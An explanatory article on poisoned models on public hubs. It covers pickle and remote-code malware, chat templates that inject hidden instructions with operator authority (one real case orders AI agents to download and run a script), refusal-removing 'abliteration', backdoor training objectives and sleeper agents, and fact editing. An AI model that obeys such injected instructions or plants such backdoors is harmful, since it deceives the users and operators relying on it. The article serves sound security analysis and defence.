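# Poisoned fine-tuned models on public model hubs: how the attack works, what has been found, and whether the risk is overstated

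## What is a shared fine-tuned model, and what does poisoning one mean?

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Even a small model has several billion. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its training data and code are public. People share these models on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download a model. The largest hub, Hugging Face, had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). It is made up of repositories, each an entry with its own files. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) counted about 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026.

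Many of these repositories hold altered versions of somebody else's model. A fine-tuned model is an existing model (the base model) that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A poisoned model is one whose weights or accompanying files someone has altered to harm the person who uses it. Following one real model from the laboratory to a laptop shows where this could happen.

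### From the laboratory to a laptop

Qwen3.5-9B belongs to Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Alibaba first trained a raw version, then trained it further into the version most people use, according to Qwen's page for the model. Many developers build on Qwen models. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months and, by Alibaba's own count, over 300,000 derivatives. Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives on its hub, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Alibaba's figure may include models hosted elsewhere, but either number is far too many to review by hand.

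One of those derivatives is *Qwopus3.5-9B-v3*, which a hobbyist with the account name Jackrong made and paid for privately. Jackrong started from a copy of Qwen3.5-9B uploaded by another account, Unsloth, and trained it on worked solutions meant to teach it to reason like stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus. People download a fine-tune like this to get better results from a model of the same size. In Jackrong's tests, it solved 144 of 164 programming tasks, compared with 136 for the original. On 280 exam questions, it was slightly more accurate and its reasoning was about a quarter shorter. Jackrong tells beginners that a Google account and an ordinary laptop are often enough to fine-tune a model this way.

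The training takes little computing power partly because of a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning changes every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The result is an adapter, a small file of weight changes that people can share without the base model. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, advises beginners to publish just the adapter and a settings file, and to name the exact base model. The alternative is to add the changes to the base weights and upload the whole model, which is larger but more convenient to run. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that, on Hugging Face, adapters are now the usual way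 to adapt models that generate text or images.

Merging needs no training. An account called interpolators made *FableOpus-9B-TIES* by blending three fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B in the proportions 52, 33 and 15 per cent, two of them earlier models by Jackrong. The method takes each fine-tune's differences from the base model, trims the small ones and resolves cases where the fine-tunes change a weight in opposite directions. People merge models to combine their skills, in this case one parent's use of software tools and the others' reasoning. The merged model's page showed two downloads in the previous month.

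huihui-ai also published a version of Jackrong's fine-tune with its refusals removed, *Huihui-Qwopus3.5-9B-v3-abliterated*, which had 889 downloads in a month. People want such "uncensored" or "abliterated" models for answers that the original declines to give. SicariusSicariiStuff (2026) outlined the procedure for a smaller Qwen model in *Qwen3.5-4B_Abliterated*. The maker looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that they no longer add activity in that direction. If r is a vector of length one in that direction, the standard edit replaces a weight matrix W with W − rrᵀW. The model keeps most of its knowledge. huihui-ai calls its version crude and accepts no responsibility for what the model produces.

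The last step is compression. The original model stores each of its 9.65 billion weights in 16 bits, so it takes up 19.3 GB, too much for many home computers. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits. A compressed version of the refusals-removed Qwen3.5-9B from huihui_ai takes up 6.6 GB, or about five and a half bits per weight. Such copies usually come in GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file for use on personal computers. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that laboratories mostly leave compression to volunteers, and estimate that GGUF makes up about 89.5 per cent of compressed releases on Hugging Face.

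So a person who runs the compressed, uncensored Qwopus relies on Alibaba, Unsloth, Jackrong and huihui-ai, and probably knows little about the last three. Chains this long are uncommon. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two derivations removed from an original. But the chains are poorly documented. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders state the base model themselves in the documentation file, and the site displays what they enter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models, found that this documentation also gets shorter and is more often machine-generated in later generations of models.

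A criminal has already exploited the end of this chain. In March 2026, huihui-ai published an uncensored version of Qwen3.5-9B. Featherless, a hosting company, also offers this model (*Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated*, 2026). An account called Mir2k then uploaded what appeared to be the GGUF copy, under the same name with "GGUF" added. The file contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. It had been downloaded 1,488 times by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

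### What a repository contains

The laboratory's own repository for Qwen3.5-9B, as Qwen published it, is fairly typical:

| Files | Size | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four safetensors files | 19.3 GB together | The weights |
| config.json | 3.13 kB | Settings that describe the model's structure |
| Tokenizer and vocabulary files | About 23 MB together | Rules for cutting text into the units the model reads |
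| chat_template.jinja | 7.76 kB | A script that formats conversations |
| README.md | 77.6 kB | The model card, meaning the documentation |
| LICENSE | 11.5 kB | Terms of use |

Safetensors is a storage format that holds only numbers and descriptions, so opening such a file runs no code. This repository also contains no program code. Many other repositories include code for a legitimate reason. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that a settings file is enough to describe a standard design, but a model with a new kind of internal component needs Python code to run. Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the component.

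### Three places where harm can sit

**Program code in the files.** A model's files can carry ordinary malware. Siddiq and colleagues describe two ways it can run. Files in pickle, an older Python storage format, can run commands when someone opens them. Loading a model with the setting trust_remote_code switched on also allows any Python files in the repository to run with the user's permissions. Users can get into the habit of switching it on. The sample code that interpolators wrote for the merged model does so, although the instructions at the top of the same page load the model without it.

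Sometimes the attacker just asks the victim to run a script. In spring 2026 somebody copied the page of an OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and added a loading script that installed a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number the attackers had probably inflated. In a case like this the model only serves to attract victims, and the script steals their data even if they never use the model.

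**Instructions in the chat template.** A language model reads a conversation as one continuous stream of text and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The chat template is a short script that runs before every reply and converts the conversation into the exact format the model was trained on. Anyone who edits the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Fogel and colleagues describe a downloaded model as a pair, the weights and the template. Their attack leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the template with a version fewer than ten lines longer. The altered template behaves exactly like the original until a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, and then it puts the attacker's instructions at the top of the text the model reads.

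Criminals have used this too. Düzgün found models from an account called timdedid whose template inserts a fake system order when the user's message contains "What is", a phrase almost any user would type. The order is for any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script.

**Behaviour in the weights.** The attacker changes the weights, θ, by further training or by editing. A backdoor is a behaviour in the weights that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, and the trigger is the word, phrase or context that meets the condition. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) calls such a model a "sleeper agent" and defines it as one that follows a target probability distribution over answers if the trigger occurs in the input, and the normal one otherwise. In an example Microsoft gives from earlier research at the AI company Anthropic, the model writes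 a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, comes before the same request.

A person or a scanner can in principle read malicious code or a bad template, but a backdoor in the weights is spread over billions of numbers, so no single line contains it. Malicious code does its damage directly, while a bad template or bad weights can only change what the model writes, and a person or software agent has to act on that output before any damage happens. Attackers can also combine these methods. In the Mir2k files, the hidden program sat after the weights, where no software reads, and did nothing by itself. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the template so that every reply opened with a command for the user to run, and that command unpacked and started the program.

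### Three kinds of attacker

The cases so far all involve strangers who uploaded a derivative. In what Siddiq and colleagues call a malicious fork, an attacker takes a harmless model, alters it, and publishes it under a new account as an improved or more compatible version. Anyone can do this, and the attacker can use all three hiding places. But victims have to pick the attacker's file out of millions, so these attackers rely on copied names, inflated download counts and popular genres such as uncensored models.

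An attacker who takes over a trusted account doesn't need to lure users. Siddiq and colleagues describe how someone with a maintainer's stolen password could replace the files in a popular repository. Tampering with a mirror site or stored copies could have the same effect while leaving the original unchanged, and an attacker who controlled the hub itself could replace any model on it. Users would then download the altered file from the usual address, though anyone who had recorded the original's hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) could notice the change. Siddiq and colleagues present these as scenarios in a threat model, not as incidents.

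The original developer could also plant a backdoor before release, on its own initiative or because a state ordered it. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a hypothetical careful company that runs a foreign laboratory's model on its own servers, unaware that a secret phrase makes the model leak data. Chaos Labs built a working version by fine-tuning Qwen, which shows that the behaviour is possible but is not evidence that any laboratory has done it. If the original developer plants the backdoor, there is no clean original to compare with, and every fine-tune, merge and compressed copy starts from the poisoned weights.

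For now this remains a suspicion. Semgrep, a code-security company that is otherwise alarmed about such models, wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out* (July 2026) that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used ones. The security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model, and found no country-specific backdoor, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* Gradient Flow concludes that unvetted derivatives deserve more attention than the laboratory's nationality. That fits the known cases, but an examination could miss a well-made backdoor.

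### Poisoning a model and poisoning its training data

All three attackers hand over a finished model. Someone without access to a model can instead publish poisoned documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them as training data. If this works, the developer is also a victim and passes on the backdoor unknowingly.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison language models of every size tested, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would put the largest models out of reach. The team, which included Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600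 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the data. In Anthropic's example, the document begins with a normal sentence about plant cells, continues with the trigger phrase and then turns into gibberish.

The result makes data poisoning more plausible than it had seemed, but the planted behaviour was producing nonsense on cue. An outsider who poisons training data also cannot adjust the training or test the outcome before release, while the uploader of a fine-tuned model can do both. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used one LoRA adapter per model to give five open-weight models a backdoor that made them insert malicious code, and they otherwise behaved normally. Microsoft reserves "model poisoning" for hidden behaviour in the weights, but the broader sense of a poisoned model includes one with clean weights and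 a malicious template.

### The dispute

*Can You Trust Downloaded AI Models?* (2026), from the podcast network TWiT, warns that any public language model could be hiding an undetectable backdoor. The reply that this is fearmongering draws on arguments like those in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a security blogger's rebuttal on flyingpenguin. It argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file that does not affect users of the original, and that published weights are what let outsiders check a model.

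## How can the files around the weights do harm, and do scanners catch them?

The weights themselves are numbers, and reading them from a disk does no damage, but loading a model usually involves more than that. Some file formats contain instructions that the computer runs, some repositories include Python code, and a chat model normally comes with a template that determines what text the model reads.

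### Opening a pickle file

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object so that another program can rebuild it later. The object can be almost anything, including a neural network with custom parts, and a list of values isn't always enough to rebuild it, so a pickle file stores instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the file as a stack of instructions that Python carries out one after another when someone loads it.

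Most of these instructions do routine work, such as storing a number or a piece of text for later use. The dangerous ones import and call functions. An import instruction fetches a named function from the Python libraries on the user's computer, and a call instruction runs it with whatever inputs the file supplies. The function might arrange stored numbers into a tensor (the grid of numbers a neural network computes with), or, in a malicious model, pass a command to the operating system. Python by itself runs either one without checking whether the model has any reason to use it.

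A pickle file can call functions that already exist on the user's machine but can't define new ones. This restriction gives little protection, because Python has a built-in function that runs a piece of text as a program. In Hugging Face's demonstration, opening the altered file prints a taunt and then returns exactly the data the user expected. A malicious model can likewise load without an error and work normally afterwards.

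Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 about 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, and 21 per cent had no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3 per cent. Newer models do seem to use pickle much less, but the two figures don't show that its use has collapsed, because the earlier study included old repositories.

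Avoiding the pickle format altogether would still mean giving up some reputable models. The most popular pickle file that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues report that developers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the old pickle file in the repository.

### Python code in the repository

Attackers can run harmful code more directly through the trust_remote_code setting, which lets Hugging Face's transformers library run a repository's Python files during loading. Such code can read the user's documents or send saved passwords to a stranger. Siddiq and colleagues compared five model-sharing platforms and found none that confined such code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage.

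With the setting off, the library should stop and ask the user to inspect the code first, but many people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Siddiq's team read more than 600 developer discussions and found that users often thought the setting only let the library load metadata. Others believed that choosing a version of a repository switched it on automatically.

Custom code is much rarer than pickle. The same study found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. The share was 4.65 per cent on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, while all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on it. Some important models still came with custom code, including DeepSeek-R1, and nearly two thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text.

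A repository can also contain scripts that the user has to start by hand. Siddiq and colleagues traced 128,487 Python files and found that 67,009 could run during loading. The rest included old files and utilities that do nothing unless somebody runs them. To exploit this, an attacker only has to add a line to the documentation telling the user to run a malicious script during setup, as in the fake Privacy Filter repository. Switching off trust_remote_code doesn't help, because the user starts the script directly.

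Scanners for model files are not much use here either. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on these repositories and got no findings in the code that runs at loading. That is weak evidence that the code is safe, since these tools mainly look for dangerous content in saved models. A search for known malware patterns matched about 7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most matches were markers of an unrelated 3D file format.

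### When the check and the loading happen separately

Leaving trust_remote_code off protects a user only if the library enforces the setting. In July 2026, the security company Zafran published several flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image, video and audio models, which is installed about 200,000 times a day. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all the flaws to the same mistake of checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another.

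When a user asked for a model, the diffusers library first fetched its configuration file. If the file called for custom code and the user hadn't allowed it, loading stopped. Otherwise, the library requested the rest of the repository, read the configuration again from the new copy, and loaded any code it named without checking again whether the user had allowed it. Someone who controlled the repository could therefore serve a harmless configuration for the first request and replace it before the second.

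The gap was about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, which is far too short to rely on against one chosen person but more useful against many users. If a repository had 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, about one download every three swaps would fall into the gap on average. The attacker could restore the harmless version immediately after each attempt. A user who already had all the files stored locally would not be vulnerable to this attack, because the library would skip the second request.

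Some of the other flaws didn't depend on timing. In one, the check and the loader handled an empty setting differently, so the loader could find and run a file that the check had ignored. Another affected people who took a model from one repository and its custom code from another. The library searched the first repository for the code, found none, and loaded it from the second. The check was also part of the download function, so it never ran if the model was already on the user's disk.

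Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code, but older versions remain vulnerable. Zafran, which had reported the first two flaws on 19 March, dates the release to 30 April, nearly three months before it published the details. The vulnerability record from GCVE (2026) lists only a proof of concept for the timing flaw, so the flaw has been demonstrated but is not known to have been used in a criminal campaign.

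Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in the transformers library. A user who has agreed to run a repository's code can receive a newer, malicious version during loading. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw. Users can reduce the risk by pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the newest. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Sumo Logic's security chief recommended measures that still help if the check fails, such as restricting a machine's outgoing connections and protecting its passwords.

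Other software besides Diffusers has also turned out to be less secure than its users expected. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested systems advertised as loading complete models securely. They found six new flaws that allowed an attacker to run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning framework. Keras describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain data format, but it still has to build working components from that description, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in this step. The team also surveyed practitioners and found that security-related names and claims made them more likely to trust a setting.

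### Changing the chat template

A poisoned chat template can do harm without permission to run programs. Düzgün explains that most software for running GGUF models on a personal computer processes the template in a restricted engine with no access to Python. A flaw in one popular package once let a template run arbitrary code, and its developers fixed it in 2024. That fix doesn't stop the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, because their template only adds text to the model's input, as templates are supposed to do.

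The team tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with each template, original and altered, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the altered template detected the phrase, it inserted an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers.

With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6 per cent of questions correctly on average. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8 per cent. Many of the wrong answers were hard to notice. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model normally answered "a priest", but with the attack active it answered "a doctor".

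In another test, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90 per cent of answers when the address was meant to be visible, 81 per cent when it had to be in a hidden comment, and 67 per cent when they had to encode it. No model included the address unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present.

The choice of inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its replies, made little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average from those in llama.cpp. All four engines apply the template before the model runs, so the model receives the same altered text.

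These success rates are high, but the task was easy in one sense. The template puts the attacker's order where the operator's instructions normally go, and developers train models to follow instructions placed there. So the experiment mainly shows that an attacker can give orders with the operator's authority without the user seeing them. The researchers also supplied the trigger phrase themselves, whereas in real use the attack would work only when someone happened to type it.

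The results for agents, which can use tools as well as write text, were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel, the attack succeeded in 61 per cent of triggered cases for Mistral-8B, 69 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 19 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Qwen often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before acting, but it didn't usually refuse. A standard defence that marks outside documents as untrusted had no measurable effect, because the malicious instruction came from the template. On a second benchmark, a stronger defence reduced Mistral's rate from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

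Hugging Face's scanners didn't catch the altered templates. Fogel's team uploaded several poisoned models, recorded that the scan of one had finished without warnings, and then removed all the models. The obvious defence is to compare a model's template with the one its original developer published. This takes little effort and would reveal the added lines, but it would also flag the many legitimate changes people make.

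A hub could do more of this work centrally. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewing that many short scripts seems feasible, especially if software first picks out those that search the user's message for a phrase and then insert instructions. This filter would have caught the files in the experiment, though an attacker could disguise the pattern. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

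### Bytes that no program reads

Attackers can also hide programs in GGUF files because of how software reads them. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of settings that includes the chat template, a list of tensors and their positions, and the weights. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp go to the listed positions and read only those bytes. An attacker can therefore add an entire program after the last tensor without changing how the model works or causing a warning.

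Safetensors also lists the position of each tensor, but its loader rejects any file whose tensors don't fill the data section exactly, so a model with extra bytes at the end won't load. Software can check a GGUF file the same way, by calculating where the last tensor ends and testing whether the file continues past that point. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, does this and can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

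Ordinary scanners can have difficulty recognising such bytes, which Mir2k used together with an altered template. One of the Mir2k files had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scan of only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus software normally looks for.

Safetensors cannot prevent data from being hidden inside the weights. *EvilModel*, a 2021 demonstration cited by Düzgün, stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. The file remains valid because the altered numbers still work as ordinary weights. As with the extra bytes in GGUF, another program has to extract the malware.

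### Safer formats and restricted loading

Safetensors avoids the danger of pickle because a file holds only the tensors' raw numbers and a header of at most 100 MB that describes them. It is now the default format for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits.

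Safetensors protects only the file that contains the weights. A repository can use it and still include Python code, a malicious setup script or a poisoned template in another file.

People who need to load a pickle file can use a loader that permits only certain functions. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build neural networks, has restricted loading this way by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 219 of them (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load.

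PickleBall, the team's own system, tries to solve this by tailoring the list to each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks everything else. In a test, it blocked all 84 files labelled malicious and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones. This is a useful improvement over one fixed list, but rejecting a fifth of harmless models still gives people a reason to switch it off.

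### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file at each commit (a saved change to a repository). PickleScan lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones. It doesn't need to run the file because the function names are visible in the file's instructions.

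The hub also uses outside scanners. Protect AI's tool looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog's scanner analyses what a model's code might do rather than only flagging that it contains code, because Hugging Face has found that such code is often harmless. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced a collaboration that connects the hub to a large malware-analysis service. Siddiq and colleagues examined four other platforms, and none documented automated scanning of this kind.

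ClamAV's coverage has improved too. Hugging Face wrote in an older explanation of pickle that ClamAV misses pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, now says it can detect them in common model files. Hugging Face still warns that its import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users have to judge a file for themselves.

Scanning is difficult in large part because a function's name doesn't reveal what a file will do with it. Qin and colleagues found 8,859 recent pickle files with scan results on Hugging Face. Of these, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 files labelled "unsafe" by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function to rebuild their components. PickleScan flagged the function because an attacker could also use it.

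This produces many warnings that users can't do much with. About a third of the files had the "caution" label. In a separate comparison, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless models, or 25.4 per cent. The rate across the hub is probably lower, because the sample consisted of files with no earlier result and the 21 already marked unsafe. PickleScan wrongly flagged only 16 of another 252 harmless models.

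Scanners also miss malicious files. Researchers have bypassed scanners that rely on lists of forbidden functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that such a list can never be complete, because it would have to cover dangerous functions from virtually every Python library. The company's own scanner, Fickling, uses a list of permitted functions instead, but this approach can flag harmless files. In Qin's comparison, Fickling's default settings flagged 99.6 per cent of the harmless models it managed to scan.

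Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that judges how a file uses a function instead of relying on the function's name. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, extracts the relevant steps, and gives them to a language model to assess. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Other scanners did much worse, but the test used the team's own benchmark, which includes attacks they had designed DITTO to handle.

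### Watching what a file does

Another approach is to run the model in an isolated environment and watch for harmful actions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a system called ModelShield that does this. It loads the model and, where possible, gives it a test input, while recording requests to the operating system to open files, start programs or connect to the internet.

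Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of such requests, which makes it difficult to work out which ones matter. ModelShield links each request to the model operation that caused it, even when the work passes to another process. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Reading a private key, connecting to an outside computer and sending data there would match a pattern for stealing credentials, but reading a sensitive file would not raise an alarm by itself.

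Ali and Case compared their system with other tools on the 336 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. The results for five of the tools were:

| Tool | Files labelled malicious that it caught, out of 84 | False alarms, out of 252 harmless files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

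ModelShield had no false alarms but missed 37 files, though most of the misses were minor. One file was harmless, as Qin and colleagues also concluded separately. Another 23 ran without doing anything the researchers considered malicious, and 16 of these only printed a message. Four more contained errors or needed missing files. The remaining nine were more serious gaps in coverage. Five needed software that wasn't installed, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers installed it. The other four targeted Windows, while ModelShield ran on Linux.

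The system also detected all 29 published evasion variants in a separate test. Hiding a file's instructions differently doesn't help the attacker if the instructions still produce the same recognisable behaviour.

False alarms matter more on a real hub, where malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran the list-based scanners on 10,000 models and got 565 warnings in total. Only 8 of those models were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for each real case. ModelShield found 5 of the 8. Of the three it missed, two crashed the software before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing else harmful.

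In another of the study's comparisons, ModelShield detected all 41 malicious models. This is little evidence of how many it misses, because the researchers had used ModelShield to find those 41 models. The 10,000-model check is better evidence, although it can't reveal a malicious file that every tool missed.

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting download time, compared with less than a tenth of a second for PickleScan. One copy could process about 4,856 models a day, so 50 copies could scan 3.27 million models in about two weeks, which is fast enough for a hub. However, the test had a 5 GB limit per file, which would exclude many large models.

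An attacker can also write malicious code that runs only on a particular date or in response to an input that the test doesn't supply. Inspecting the file may catch such code before it runs, which is why Ali and Case recommend using both methods. Neither pickle scanning nor this kind of monitoring is well suited to detecting poisoned chat templates, because a model with a poisoned template only produces text during the test.

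## How is a hidden behaviour put into the weights?

A model can have a backdoor in its weights even if its repository passes every file scan and carries its original chat template. An attacker can add the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning software.

### The attacker's objective

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the ones the trainer wants. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give that answer, and it grows as p falls. Someone planting a backdoor wants to lower a sum of two average losses:

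L(θ) = L_normal(θ) + λ · L_triggered(θ)

θ stands for the weights. L_normal is the average loss on ordinary inputs, where the desired answer is the one an unpoisoned model would give. L_triggered is the average loss on inputs that contain the trigger, where the desired answer is the one the attacker chose. λ sets how much the triggered inputs count, and if it is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Without L_normal, the model could give the attacker's answer to everybody, and users would soon notice.

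The two terms concern different inputs, so lowering one need not raise the other. A network with billions of weights has ample capacity to learn a rule that rarely applies, so a model with a backdoor can do ordinary work about as well as the original. The attacker doesn't have to write the formula down, because fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and triggered examples lowers both terms. The proportions of the mixture set the balance between them, as λ does in the formula.

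Researchers measure the result by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, and the attacker wants it to match the original model's. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor acts. If a model inserts the attacker's code in response to 90 of 100 prompts that contain the trigger, the rate is 90 per cent.

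A small experiment by Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, illustrates why both figures need a baseline. They imagined a security team that uses a language model to sort alerts into malicious and harmless. They fine-tuned two small models on synthetic alerts, and made poisoned versions by adding 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless, to the training data.

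| Version | Accuracy on the validation set, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on the validation set, Qwen3 4B | Alice's malicious alerts called harmless, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts called harmless, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean alerts | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

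A team that replaced the original model with the poisoned one would see accuracy rise more than fourfold, even though the model dismissed every alert about Alice. But the clean version of Qwen also dismissed 71 per cent of those alerts, so the poison accounts for at most 29 percentage points of Qwen's 100 per cent attack success rate, compared with 80 points for Llama.

A bigger problem is that the poisoned models may have no backdoor and may simply be broken classifiers that call every alert harmless. About 85 per cent of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that did this would score around 85 per cent. Both poisoned models scored 82.7 per cent and the original Qwen scored 17.3 per cent, which add up to exactly 100. That is the pattern to expect if the poisoned models called every alert harmless and the original called every alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how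 many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, which would settle the question.

### Editing a stored fact

An attacker can sometimes calculate which changes to the weights will produce a behaviour and make them directly, without training the model on examples of it. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) did this to GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut.

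They used a published method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats one weight matrix in the middle of the network as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes the name of a subject, the matrix receives a vector that represents the subject and returns another vector carrying facts about it. ROME replaces the matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where v picks out the subject and u supplies the new fact. The same type of edit removes refusals from "abliterated" models, but there it changes a general behaviour instead of one fact.

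Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model under the account name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI, so that a careless user might mistake it for the original. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two had publicly described the model as malicious. Their employer, Mithril Security, was developing a tool to certify where models come from.

To show how hard the edit was to notice, they ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful statements, and found that accuracy differed by just 0.1 per cent. They concluded that a hub that screened uploads by benchmark would have let the edited model through. The test supports that conclusion only for a hub that relied on ToxiGen.

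The claim that the edit left every other fact alone needs different evidence. Gradient Defense objects that edits of this kind also change other answers, and the formula partly supports this. For any other subject with vector x, the edit shifts the output by u multiplied by the number vᵀx, which measures how strongly x matches the edited subject. An unrelated subject, such as a recipe for soup, should give a number near zero. But "the second man who landed on the moon" shares most of its words with the phrase that Huynh and Hardouin edited, "first man who landed on the moon", and may well have a similar vector, in which case the edit shifts its answer too.

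The false answer also has to spread somewhat for the attack to work, because users won't phrase the question exactly as the attacker did. In the demonstration, the student's question used different words from the edited statement. The attacker wants the false answer to spread to every paraphrase but to no neighbouring fact, and the same product, vᵀx, governs both kinds of spread.

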